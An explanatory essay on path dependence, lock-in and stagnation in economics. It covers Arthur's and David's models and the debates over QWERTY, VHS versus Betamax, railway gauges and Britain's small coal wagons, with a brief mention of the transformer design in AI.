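# Path dependence and lock-in as causes of technological stagnation, and whether they apply to AI

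## What do path dependence, lock-in and stagnation mean?

The rails are 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 mm) apart on more than half of the world's railway routes. George Stephenson, the English engineer who built early modern railways, kept the width he knew from tramways near Newcastle, which were first laid for horse-drawn coal carts. Trains now run on track of this width at 300 kilometres per hour.

Economists call an outcome of this kind path dependent. Paul David and W. Brian Arthur developed the idea in the 1980s, and others have since extended it from rails and keyboards to whole economies. Some economic historians use it to partly explain why certain regions grew and others fell behind. People who discuss path dependence often worry that early choices can make later change too expensive, so that a technology, a research field or a country might stagnate even though a better course was open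 to it. The same concern now arises for artificial intelligence, where most large language models (the systems behind chatbots) use one design from 2017, the transformer.

### The terms

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. A marble dropped into a round bowl settles at the bottom, whichever side it starts from. In an egg box, it settles in one of many hollows, and which one depends on how it rolled. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, formally defines a path-dependent process as one in which the long-run probability of each outcome depends on what has happened along the way.

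History can affect what happens in every period without changing the long-run outcome, as the complexity researcher Page (2005) points out in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*. For example, a factory may keep its old machines because it has already paid for them. Its costs depend on that purchase for some years, but when the machines wear out, it buys whatever a newcomer would buy. The economic historian Puffert regards this as the most trivial form of path dependence, since it lasts only as long as the equipment does.

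Railway gauges from the early nineteenth century are still in use, although no gauge-specific equipment from that time remains in service. This is partly because of technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system must fit each other, so nobody can change one part alone. A railway almost never renews all its track and rolling stock at once, so it replaces a worn wheel set with another that fits the existing track, and later replaces the track to fit the wheels.

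The other part is increasing returns to adoption, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Makers may learn by making, so that cost falls or quality rises with each unit. Users may gain from compatibility, as a railway does when its neighbours' wagons can run on its lines. Page argues that neither increasing returns nor path dependence implies the other. If one option is so far ahead that everybody picks it from the start, increasing returns only widen its lead, and history doesn't affect the outcome. Constraints can also produce path dependence without increasing returns. For example, a town that builds an airport on its only flat land can't use that land for other projects that need it.

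Switching cost is the cost of moving to another technology, including retraining, new equipment and coordination. Coordination is often the difficult part, because a railway that converts its gauge when its neighbours do not pays for the conversion and loses its connection to their tracks.

Lock-in occurs when these forces are strong enough that users or researchers stay with one technology because no one gains by being the only one to leave. They might all be happier with a different technology if they switched together. David compares lock-in to a region that traps whatever enters it until an outside shock changes the terrain. He uses the term neutrally. People can be locked in to the best option available, one as good as any other, or one they all regret.

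Stagnation is a long slowdown or halt in the growth of technical capability or productivity. A one-off loss, even a large one, is not stagnation.

Longtermists, who hold that effects on the very distant future matter a great deal morally, use "stagnation" and "lock-in" in a different sense. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Bostrom (2013) describes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly reach. This could happen, for example, under a stable world regime that blocks new technology. William MacAskill, another philosopher, is concerned with values and institutions that could persist for as long as civilisation does. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he finds "lock-in" an awkward label for this because it suggests a state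 that nobody can leave, while in some of the cases he fears most, the people in power could change course but never will. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily have gone the other way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. Technological lock-in usually lasts for years or decades, and it can happen without any ruler wanting it, because each user has a reason to wait for the others to switch.

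### Three claims that often come as one

People who say that a technology "got stuck" are often claiming that past events determined the outcome, that the outcome is worse than an attainable alternative, and that it slowed later progress. Each claim needs its own evidence, because none implies the next.

Path dependence can be harmless. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* gives the example of a man who parts his hair on the left one morning on a whim and keeps doing so for life. The whim explains the parting, but he has lost nothing. The paper makes the same point with home video recorders. If VHS and Betamax, the rival cassette formats of the 1970s and 1980s, had been equally good, one would still probably have taken over, because users wanted to swap tapes and rent films, and chance could have settled which. An economist who looked only at the quality of the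 machines could not have predicted the winner, but no buyer would have been worse off.

A bad outcome does not prove that path dependence caused it. A tax or a badly drawn rule can keep people using a poor technology regardless of what happened earlier, and they will drop it once the tax or rule is removed. David, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, states the general result that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, although the two can arise from similar conditions. David (2005) calls the bad cases of path dependence "QWERTY-effects", after the typewriter keyboard that made the subject famous.

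Whether an outcome is inferior depends on the alternative it is compared with. Many railway engineers think the standard gauge is too narrow and would choose a broader one if they could start again. Puffert reports that they also think the gain in operating efficiency would not repay the cost of conversion. The standard gauge is therefore worse than a broader gauge chosen at the start would have been, but as far as anyone can tell, keeping it is no worse than converting now.

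Liebowitz and Margolis based a classification on this difference, and much of the later dispute is about it. "First-degree" path dependence covers cases like the hair parting, where history matters but nothing is lost. In "second-degree" path dependence, people chose as well as their knowledge allowed and later learned that another path would have been better. They may regret the choice, but Liebowitz and Margolis don't call it inefficient, because nobody could have acted on information that did not yet exist. "Third-degree" path dependence is remediable inefficiency, a worse outcome that people could correct for a net gain or could have avoided with what they knew at the time. In their view, only this is a market failure, and they doubt that it is common.

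David thinks the test is badly made. If everyone involved would come out ahead after paying every cost of moving, including the cost of bargaining over it, then rational people should already have moved, and a category defined in this way will be almost empty by construction. He has a second complaint that seems to me the stronger,

 because it does not depend on how rational anyone is. The expense of escaping may itself be a consequence of the early choice, and a different choice might have spared everybody that expense. "Not worth fixing now" is compatible with a real loss. It also matters who would do the fixing, since a state can sometimes arrange a move that private users cannot. A claim that people are stuck with something worse therefore needs a date and an agent: attainable when, and for whom?

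Even if a critic established all of this, it would not follow that progress slowed. Engineers who would have preferred a broader gauge still increased train speeds from the pace of a coal cart to 300 kilometres per hour on the narrower one. Lock-in may even speed up progress for a time, because experience with one design accumulates faster when everybody uses it.

Improvement within a locked-in system can look better than it is. David observes that much ingenuity goes into patches and workarounds for old decisions. Programmers, for example, had to repair software whose date formats threatened to fail in the year 2000. They had to work on the existing code, though other formats that nobody had adopted might have been trivial to modify. Economists count such repairs as productive investment, and locally they are progress, but David argues that some of the spending is the deferred cost of hasty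 choices. Rising output therefore does not show that the path was harmless, and someone who blames the path for a slowdown still has to show that output would have risen faster on another one.

### Losing level and losing growth

A numerical example shows the difference between a technology that is worse and one that is slower to improve. Suppose capability would grow by 2% a year if all went well. In one world, people adopt a tool that makes them 10% less productive but doesn't change the growth rate. In another, they adopt an approach that is no worse at first but improves by 1% a year instead of 2%. The table sets starting capability at 100 in the world with neither problem.

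| Years elapsed | No loss (2% growth) | Tool 10% slower (2% growth) | Slower improvement (1% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 110 | 110 |
| 50 | 269 | 242 | 164 |
| 100 | 724 | 652 | 270 |

The slower tool reduces capability by 10% once, and the loss stays at 10%. With 2% annual growth, people reach every later milestone a little over five years late. The slower approach reduces annual growth from 2% to 1%, so the shortfall compounds. After *t* years, capability is (1.01/1.02)^*t* of what it could have been. After 50 years that is about 61%, which puts people 25 years behind, and the delay keeps growing.

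The standard keyboard layout is an example of lock-in to a slower tool. Puffert cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that the layout is about 10% less efficient than its alternatives. If Norman is right, people lose some time when they type, but the estimate gives no reason to think that keyboards hold back the growth of anything else. Examples like this, however well documented, cannot by themselves support a theory of stagnation.

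The two worlds are also hard to tell apart early on. The slower-growing approach starts out ahead of the slower tool, and its shortfall reaches 10% only after about eleven years. Similarly, a rival technology that starts 10% behind but improves by 2% a year, against the incumbent's 1%, needs about eleven years to catch up. Buyers who care about the next five years will sensibly stay with the incumbent, even if they know both growth rates. Usually they don't, because growth rates of untried approaches are guesses, and many promising rivals would have disappointed. This is why a claim of slowed progress is so much harder to prove than a claim about a keyboard, which someone can test by timing typists.

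### Fragility

A system can perform well and improve quickly but still be fragile, meaning that it fails badly when conditions change. Saying that a system is fragile is a fourth claim, separate from the other three. Fragility does not require path dependence, because people may choose a fragile design uninfluenced by earlier choices, simply because it does best in the conditions they expect.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Design A yields 110 in an ordinary year and 20 in a bad one, while design B yields 100 and 80. If one year in twenty is bad, A averages 105.5 and B averages 99, so A is the better choice over a long horizon. If one year in five is bad, A averages 92 and B averages 96. The two designs break even when one year in seven is bad. Nobody can learn about B's advantage in bad years from a run of good ones, because A yields more in every good year. Average yield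 is also a poor guide for a user who cannot survive a single year at 20.

Lock-in affects how long the damage lasts. Users who can switch to B within a season lose only that season to a bad spell, but if B needs different equipment and skills that nobody has kept up, they may face several bad years while they rebuild it. But a shock can also break the lock-in. Farmers tend to settle on the same method of pest control as their neighbours, for reasons much like those that keep a railway gauge in place, and Puffert notes that new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes displaced the local method.

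## How can small early events decide which technology wins?

The railway gauge or method of pest control that a group of neighbours settles on may depend on who happened to choose first. Economists noticed long ago that such a lead can reinforce itself. As Arthur recounts in *Increasing Returns*, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if several firms each gained from growing, the market would go to whatever firm "first gets a good start". Marshall had no way to predict which firm that would be. In the 1980s David set out conditions under which an early lead lasts, and Arthur built a model in which chance produces the lead.

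### What makes an early lead last

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) names three conditions under which small early events can decide which technology wins: technical interrelatedness, increasing returns (which he calls "economies of scale") and investments that are hard to reverse. He draws them from the history of the typewriter keyboard, but they apply equally well to railway gauges.

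The first two conditions keep users from switching gradually or alone. The third means that even a group that agrees to switch together must write off equipment or skills.

David adds that different people often own the parts of such a system. An employer may own the machines while the workers have the skills, and no one designs or controls the whole. The employer also has little reason to pay for retraining, since the workers can take the new skill to another firm.

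### Learning and network effects

Increasing returns can come from learning or from compatibility between users, which economists call network effects. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives supersonic aircraft as an example of learning, since they improved rapidly once designers could draw on experience in the air. Network effects can make a product more valuable even if it doesn't improve, as when a telephone becomes worth more because other people have one.

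Later buyers of an aircraft benefit from what engineers learned building earlier ones, even if those have all been scrapped, whereas a telephone is useful only if other people still have one. The owner of the first telephone also gains from every new subscriber, while the first aircraft's owner has an early design and gains nothing from improvements to later ones. Someone choosing between networks therefore has to guess what later buyers will do, but an aircraft buyer can mostly judge by what is on sale.

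### Arthur's model

Four leading journals rejected Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* over six years before it was published in 1989. It has since received more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, each when an old machine breaks down. They cannot do without a machine, so they choose whichever technology has the higher payoff for them that day and keep it. Half of them favour A and half favour B. In the version Puffert gives, each buyer gets 2 points more from the favoured technology, and every earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff.

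| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who leans towards A | 10 + 0.1 × A's adopters | 8 + 0.1 × B's adopters |
| Buyer who leans towards B | 8 + 0.1 × A's adopters | 10 + 0.1 × B's adopters |

A lead of 20 adoptions is worth 2 points, which cancels the preference. Once A is more than 20 ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A. For example, if 80 people have A and 55 have B, a buyer who prefers B gets 16 points from A and 15.5 from B. That choice adds to A's lead, so the next buyer has more reason to choose A, and nobody buys B again. If B gets more than 20 ahead instead, nobody buys A again.

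Until then, buyers follow their own leanings (assuming they also do so when the payoffs tie). Each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, a process called a random walk. The contest ends when the lead reaches 21 or −21, which Arthur calls absorbing barriers because the walk cannot leave them.

Because the coin is fair, A's expected lead at the end equals its current lead. If A leads by 7 and wins with probability *p*, then 21*p* − 21(1 − *p*) = 7, so *p* is 2/3. A lead of seven buyers, in a market that may later serve millions, therefore raises A's chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3.

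A similar argument gives the average time to lock-in. Each adoption changes a lead of *d* to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability, and the average of their squares is *d*² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by one per adoption on average. Lock-in happens when the square reaches 21², so it takes 441 adoptions on average. About half of such markets lock in within 335 adoptions, while about 8% are still open after 1,000.

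In a market that locks in after 441 adoptions, the winner has 231 users and the loser 210. Someone looking only at market shares would see 52% against 48% and might well think the contest was still open.

The order in which buyers arrive can matter more than who they are. Suppose that 21 buyers lean towards technology A and 21 towards technology B. If all those who lean towards A come first, A is 21 ahead, and the other 21 buyers choose it too. If those who lean towards B come first, all 42 choose B. If the two kinds of buyer alternate, each technology gets 21.

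Each buyer makes a sensible choice rather than a random one, and someone who knew when every old machine would fail could predict the winner. Arthur defines "historical small events" as those outside an observer's knowledge. His observer knows all the preferences and payoffs, but not the order in which buyers will choose.

Chance has a large influence on which technology wins only when the two groups of buyers are close in size. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, gives the formula for unequal groups. If 52% of arriving buyers lean towards A, then A wins 84% of the time, and at 55% it wins more than 98% of the time. A claim that an accident decided a real contest therefore needs evidence that buyers' preferences were closely split.

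The worse technology can still win by chance. Suppose the buyers who lean towards A initially get 12 points from it instead of 10, so they prefer A by 4 points while the others prefer B by 2. The average buyer would then be a point better off if everyone used A than if everyone used B. B now needs a lead of 41 to win over the buyers who lean towards A, while A still needs a lead of 21 to win over the others. A's chance of winning is therefore 41/62, or about 66%, and B wins about a third of the time.

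### When early accidents average out

A process is ergodic if it almost certainly ends up in the same place, whatever accidents happen early on. Arthur's market is non-ergodic. With evenly matched groups, technology A ends up with nearly the whole market in half of all runs and almost none of it in the other half. Adding more buyers does not bring the result closer to an even split, because buyers who arrive after lock-in all choose the same technology.

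Many goods have diminishing returns instead, which means they become less attractive as more people adopt them. Arthur points out that Norway has a limited number of good hydroelectric sites, so hydropower becomes more expensive as people build more of it, and it shares the market with oil. In the model, each adoption then subtracts 0.1 instead of adding it. When A gets more than 20 ahead, even the buyers who prefer it choose B, and A's lead shrinks. The barriers now turn the walk back instead of ending it. After 10,000 adoptions, A's share must lie between 49.9% and 50.1%, no matter which buyers came first.

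Early accidents also have no lasting effect on market shares if adoption has no effect on payoffs, even though chance plays as large a role as in the first example. One technology's lead can grow without limit, but it typically grows only with the square root of the number of buyers, so it shrinks as a share of the market. After 10,000 adoptions, the lead is usually around 100, which gives the leader about 50.5% of the market. After a million, the leader has about 50.05%.

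David illustrates increasing returns with an urn that might start with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. If the first ball is red, the share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the share only from 50% to about 50.5%. Early draws therefore change the share most. The share eventually settles down, but it can settle anywhere between none and all. Two technologies could likewise go on sharing a market in proportions set by chance. One colour takes over completely only if the feedback is stronger, for example if the chance of drawing a colour rises with the square of its number of balls.

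Every run of the urn starts with the same two balls, and runs differ only because of later draws. This is why Page distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, where a small difference at the start produces a large one later. In a path-dependent process, two markets can start identical and still end up with different technologies.

### When everyone picks the technology that improves more slowly

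In Arthur's other example, all buyers have the same preferences, and chance plays no part. The payoff from adopting A is 10 + 0.1*n* and from adopting B is 4 + 0.3*n*, where *n* is the number of previous adopters of that technology.

| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

B gives each new adopter a higher return than A after 30 adoptions. B's total return takes longer to catch up because its first adopters get less than A's. If *N* people all choose the same technology, their total return is 10*N* + 0.05*N*(*N* − 1) for A and 4*N* + 0.15*N*(*N* − 1) for B. The totals are equal at 61 adopters, and B's is higher beyond that. With 100 adopters, the totals are 1,495 for A and 1,885 for B.

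But nobody chooses B, even though its return would match A's if each had 30 adopters. The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and takes A. That raises A's return to 10.1 and leaves B's at 4, so the second buyer takes A too. By the hundredth buyer, the comparison is 19.9 with 4.

Since the buyers are all alike, the order in which they arrive makes no difference, and anyone who knew the payoffs could predict the result without knowing about any accidents of timing. The example shows that sensible individual choices can add up to a worse total. It also models stagnation more closely than the first example does, because the market settles on a technology that improves by 0.1 with each adopter instead of one that improves by 0.3.

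Correcting the choice also becomes more expensive as A spreads. At the start, a government that preferred B could subsidise the first 20 buyers at a cost of about 63 points, after which B's payoff would match A's. Once 100 people have chosen A, the government would have to subsidise 54 buyers, at a cost of about 435 points. Moving new buyers to B at that stage would raise the total payoff only if more than 161 buyers were still to come.

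Arthur warns that trying to keep both technologies in use through subsidies puts policy on a "razor-edge". In the first example, suppose A leads by 100 adoptions and the government pays a fixed subsidy to everyone who chooses B. If the subsidy is 5 points, all buyers still choose A, and if it is 15, they all choose B. If it is 10, buyers follow their own leanings again, but only until random arrivals push A's lead above 120 or below 80 and the market tips again.

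### The assumptions behind the result

Arthur assumes that anyone may use A or B and that neither has an owner who would profit from promoting it. A firm that owned B in the second example could sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the loss from later ones. This is one reason Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get trapped in this way.

He also assumes that adopters compare only the payoffs at the time they choose, without looking ahead. Foresight alone would not lead buyers to choose B in the second example, because the first buyer gets 10 from A and 4 from B however popular B later becomes. A far-sighted buyer would rather let others buy first, but the model does not allow waiting. Foresight would help more if existing users' payoffs also rose as more people adopted, as they do in a telephone network. Then 100 buyers who knew the figures, and knew that the others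 knew them, could all choose B and be better off.

Arthur also finds that lock-in can become more likely when buyers form rational expectations about what later buyers will choose. If buyers think network A will win, they have a reason to join it before it has any real lead, and joining helps it win. David likewise suggests that a system could beat its rivals merely because buyers expected it to.

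Returns also have to keep rising for long enough for one technology to take over. In the first example, if a technology gained nothing after its fifteenth adopter, popularity could add at most 1.5 points to its payoff, less than the 2-point preference. Neither technology could then attract users who preferred the other, and both would survive. Large differences between users can also keep two technologies in use. In cotton spinning, the ring frame was more efficient than the older mule but handled a narrower range of cotton grades. Arthur notes that mills had access to different qualities of raw cotton, and that the two machines shared the market until the 1920s.

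## Do markets get stuck with worse technologies?

In Arthur's basic model, nobody makes money by moving buyers from one technology to the other. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) object in *Path Dependence* that many people in real markets try to do this. If buyers drift towards technology A when everyone would be better off with B, whoever can move them to B can profit from the difference.

### The profit in a better outcome

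In Arthur's example of a technology that starts badly but improves quickly, a firm with a patent on that technology, B, could provide the 63-point subsidy for the first 20 buyers itself by selling below cost, then charge the next 80 buyers up to 948 points in total. This assumes that nobody is promoting A. If A also has an owner, the two firms will compete by offering discounts, and Liebowitz and Margolis expect B's owner to win because B creates more total value, which allows larger discounts.

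If nobody owns B, a firm may still develop a version that it can own, or lease out the machines instead of selling them. A large customer may gain by switching alone. Liebowitz and Margolis argue, for example, that firms with many typists would have changed keyboards if the gain had been worthwhile. Consumers also look ahead. In 1990, people bought computers that ran Windows, although most machines still ran the older DOS.

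They also doubt that the payoffs needed for a trap are common. The technology that is worse at first must gain more from each new adopter than its rival does, or the early choice would have been right anyway. When the gain comes from compatibility, they see little reason for one standard to benefit more than its rival.

This is why Liebowitz and Margolis count only "third-degree" path dependence, or remediable inefficiency, as a market failure. To show it, a critic must point to a feasible arrangement whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of administering it. They find no proven case in private markets. They are less confident about law and government, where nobody can get rich by owning and selling a better alternative.

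### When nobody can see the payoffs

A firm will sell B at a loss only if it expects B to improve. Puffert replies that in the cases economists usually cite, neither buyers nor suppliers knew how the rival technologies would turn out. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the same point in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers, writing that Arthur's approach applies when people form expectations from limited information. A market may also settle on one technology before anyone has had time to learn which is better.

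Liebowitz and Margolis can accept all this and call the result second-degree path dependence, a regrettable outcome that nobody could have avoided. Their disagreement with Puffert is then mainly about which question is interesting. They want to know whether a government should intervene, while Puffert wants to explain why one outcome happened and not another.

A more substantive dispute is about evidence. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, answers that this test is circular because it assumes that markets correct their failures. He also asks why the burden of proof should fall on people who doubt that a market outcome is close to the best one, when no theorem shows that it must be.

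David is right that an employer may refuse to pay for retraining typists even when the gain exceeds the cost, because the typists can leave afterward. But anyone who wants a government to replace a standard still has to show that the change is worth the cost.

David sets fairly modest requirements for a historical case. To show path dependence, a historian needs evidence that several lasting outcomes were possible and that the people who brought about the actual one were not weighing the consequences that matter now. To show market failure, the historian also needs evidence that the feedback kept prices from guiding people to the best outcome.

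### QWERTY

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error between 1867 and 1873 to stop the typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, from jamming. Remington, an arms maker, sold the machine for $125, and by 1880 the United States had little more than 5,000 of them, which David considers a very slender lead. Other inventors had built machines without typebars, and some of these used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

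In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught from the start on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, and learners had a reason to choose the layout that most offices had. Typists could not easily change their habits, but makers of rival machines could change their keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

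Liebowitz and Margolis mostly attacked the claim that QWERTY is a bad layout. Its best-known rival is the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. David had repeated a claim from US Navy experiments that retraining typists on the Dvorak layout would pay for itself within ten days of their return to work. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reports virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

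*The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin 2001) reviews Liebowitz and Margolis's objections to the trials of the Dvorak keyboard. Dvorak's own 1936 book compared students of different ages and abilities, without a control group. The Navy's 1944 study left out part of the data on QWERTY typists. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies and owned the keyboard's patent, and Liebowitz and Margolis believe that he helped run the study. In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful experiment for the US General Services Administration and found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout was no better than giving them more training on QWERTY. He concluded that the cost of switching would never be recovered.

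Liebowitz and Margolis also cite ergonomic studies in which Dvorak typists were 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster, but they see no clear advantage in these figures. Norman's later estimate, mentioned earlier, is about 10%. Kay (2011) argues in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* that even a 2.3% advantage should be enough for a technology to beat its rivals if nothing stands in its way.

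Retraining is an obstacle to switching. For a rough estimate, suppose a typist loses 20 working days of output while retraining. If output then rises by 2.3%, making up the loss takes about 870 working days, or nearly four years. At 5% it takes 400 days, and at 10% it takes 200. A lifelong typist might gain overall in all three cases, but an employer whose typists often leave might not.

Coordination between typists and offices has also become less important. David himself noted that by the mid-1980s one Apple computer had a switch that changed the keyboard to Dvorak's layout. Someone with such a machine could leave QWERTY without waiting for anyone else, and the main remaining obstacle was the time and effort of learning the new layout. This makes it harder to argue that people who stay with QWERTY are missing a large gain.

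The evidence against Dvorak's layout does not settle how QWERTY won in the 1890s. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim about typing schools. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so when touch typing was new.

Later research makes Sholes's design look much less arbitrary. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay studied the ring of typebars inside an early Remington, where neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. He counted how often the letters on neighbouring bars appear consecutively in Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*.

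| Layout on the Remington | Risky letter pairs in the novel | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |

Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit, not by accident, although in 2011 he had read similar evidence as support for David. The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Merit in the 1870s can explain why Remington sold this layout, but not why makers of machines without typebars adopted it twenty years later. By then, typists' habits are the more likely reason. Kay's count is therefore evidence against the idea that the layout was a blunder, but it is consistent with David's view that the layout outlived its original purpose.

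*Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) describes laboratory experiments in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how likely people in a market are to stay with an inferior product. They found no cases of it, and concluded that lock-in to a worse product is mostly a theoretical concern and seldom a problem in real markets. The experiments are good evidence that people can coordinate on a better product in a laboratory, but weaker evidence about keyboards or railways, because an experiment cannot easily reproduce years of training or equipment that belongs to thousands of different owners.

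### VHS and Betamax

Sony's Betamax home video format had a two-year start on JVC's VHS, yet VHS had driven it out of the home market by the late 1980s. Arthur suggested that rental shops caused this by stocking more films for the more popular format, which attracted more buyers to it. Puffert describes research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who confirmed that this feedback existed and that it explains why Sony finally gave up. But film rental became important only after VHS was well ahead.

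Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's early lead to playing time. Sony had chosen a small cassette that recorded for one hour, too short for a film or a football game. When Sony slowed the tape to fit two hours, JVC's parent company Matsushita slowed the tape in its larger VHS cassette to fit four, and the American electronics company RCA agreed to sell the four-hour machine. RCA's machine cost $1,000. Within a week Zenith was selling a Betamax machine for $996, but buyers still preferred VHS. They had little reason to choose Betamax for its picture quality. In four comparisons by the magazine *Consumer Reports*, VHS won two, Betamax won one and the other was a tie.

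Cusumano and colleagues put more weight on alliances. JVC shared its format with several large competitors, and the group quickly built manufacturing capacity, while Sony began without major partners. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that Sony had tried hard to find partners, and that Sanyo, Toshiba and Zenith joined it. Suppliers and shops also backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to win.

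The contest between VHS and Beta may well have been path dependent, since a longer Sony cassette in 1975 could have changed the result. The claim that the worse product won is much weaker. Television broadcasters, who rarely exchanged tapes with home users, settled on Beta because it was easier to edit, so each group seems to have ended up with the format that suited it. Suppliers later agreed on one standard before launching the DVD, which is the kind of foresight Liebowitz and Margolis expect.

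### Railway gauges

Stephenson's gauge spread because his team won the contract for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for railways abroad. Their rivals had proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches (1,676 mm). Puffert concludes that if the rivals had won, or if Stephenson had learned his trade at almost any other mine, the world's railways might look very different. Of the four cases, this one has the clearest evidence that a small early event decided the outcome.

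The main loss came from having too many gauges. From the late 1830s, some engineers chose broader track for new regions to make room for more powerful locomotives. From the 1860s, others chose narrower track, which could follow tighter curves through hills and needed fewer bridges and tunnels. Most early builders expected to serve local traffic and gave little thought to distant lines. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use, and freight could not pass directly between networks with different gauges.

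North America nevertheless adopted a common gauge fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Companies combined lines into systems spanning several regions, and a company that owned the track on both sides of a break in gauge received the whole benefit of removing it. Independent railways also cooperated to convert their track. Both are examples of the profit-seeking repair that Liebowitz and Margolis describe.

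Elsewhere, the networks had grown too large to convert easily before anyone saw the need for a common gauge. Spain still uses a different gauge from France on most of its lines and has put off converting them because of the estimated $5 billion cost. Australia and Argentina each have three regional gauges. Puffert attributes these losses to a lack of foresight rather than market failure, since the early builders could not have known how traffic would develop.

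### Britain's small coal wagons

In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtailed carriages" of Britain's railways, which were smaller than the wagons used in the United States and Germany. He blamed the country's early start. Britain had built its tracks, terminals and shunting yards around small wagons, so a railway could not easily introduce larger ones without changing those too.

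Wagon owners were still renewing the old system with new small wagons in the 1920s, not just using up old ones. According to Steamindex's *Background factors*, a page on a railway-history website, the standard wagon carried 10 tons in about 1912 and 12 tons after the First World War. In 1926, private owners registered 6,043 new coal and coke wagons of 12 tons and only 215 of 20 tons, according to figures the transport minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1927).

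Most of these owners were not railways. Private owners, mostly collieries and large coal merchants, had about 550,000 coal wagons, according to an account of the period in NZETC, an online archive of New Zealand texts. This arrangement had suited everybody in the mid-nineteenth century, when the railways were glad to let collieries supply wagons. Government rules protected the owners from exploitation by the railways, and stayed in force long after conditions had changed.

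The economist Van Vleck argued in the 1990s that the small wagons were a sensible response to British conditions. A small wagon let a coal user take a small delivery by rail, without holding a large stock or paying for expensive road haulage. Liebowitz and Margolis found this convincing and cited the wagons as another supposed case of lock-in that had failed under examination.

Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Puffert, Scott found that few coal users benefited from small deliveries and that many wagons were in poor condition, with outdated brakes and lubrication. He estimated that modern, larger wagons under railway control would have saved about 56% of railway operating costs, with a social rate of return (the yearly gain to society as a whole, as a share of the money spent) of about 24%.

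Van Vleck's estimates of the gain were smaller than Scott's, mainly because Van Vleck assumed that ownership and regulation would stay the same, while Scott assumed that both would change. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which alternative to compare with the existing wagons. Scott's larger figure includes the gain from changing ownership and regulation as well as the wagons.

The railways did not realize this gain, despite its size, because new wagons would have saved them little until they had replaced a large proportion of the old ones. Until then, yards and terminals would still have had to handle both. The railways also had to carry even antiquated private wagons at set rates or compensate the owners heavily for scrapping them. This compensation was an expense to a railway, even though much of it was only a transfer between groups within the country.

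A made-up example shows how that can stop a worthwhile investment. Suppose new wagons and yards cost £100 million and save £24 million a year, in line with Scott's 24%. If the railways must also pay the old owners £60 million, and collieries and merchants get a quarter of the savings, the railways earn £18 million a year on £160 million. Their return is about 11%, less than half the return to the whole country. In Scott's account, the actual obstacles pushed the return below what the railways needed to make a profit.

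Other evidence fits his emphasis on ownership. According to Steamindex, 67% of the railways' own wagons in 1939 had been built since 1918, compared with 30% of the private fleet. Formerly private wagons later stopped for repair twice as often as railway ones. The North Eastern Railway, one of the few to supply its own coal wagons, had been building 20-ton models since the early twentieth century. But it used them for coal bound for ships, which travels in bulk anyway, so Van Vleck could accept this example too. And in 1926 the railways themselves added far more 12-ton than 20-ton wagons to their mineral fleets.

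Complaints from the time are less reliable. A writer in The Spectator (1929) recalled that one Scottish company had estimated savings of over £1 million a year in shunting after the railways pooled 300,000 of their own wagons. The writer also said that the charge for moving domestic coal 150 miles was 14 shillings in Britain and 5 in Belgium. Differences in wages, taxes or subsidies could explain some of that gap.

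After the Second World War, the government nationalised the railways and the collieries, and the railways soon replaced the small wagons. Once the state owned both sides, it mattered less which one paid for the change and which one saved money. The speed of the change suggests that divided ownership had been a large part of the problem and Britain could have had better wagons earlier.

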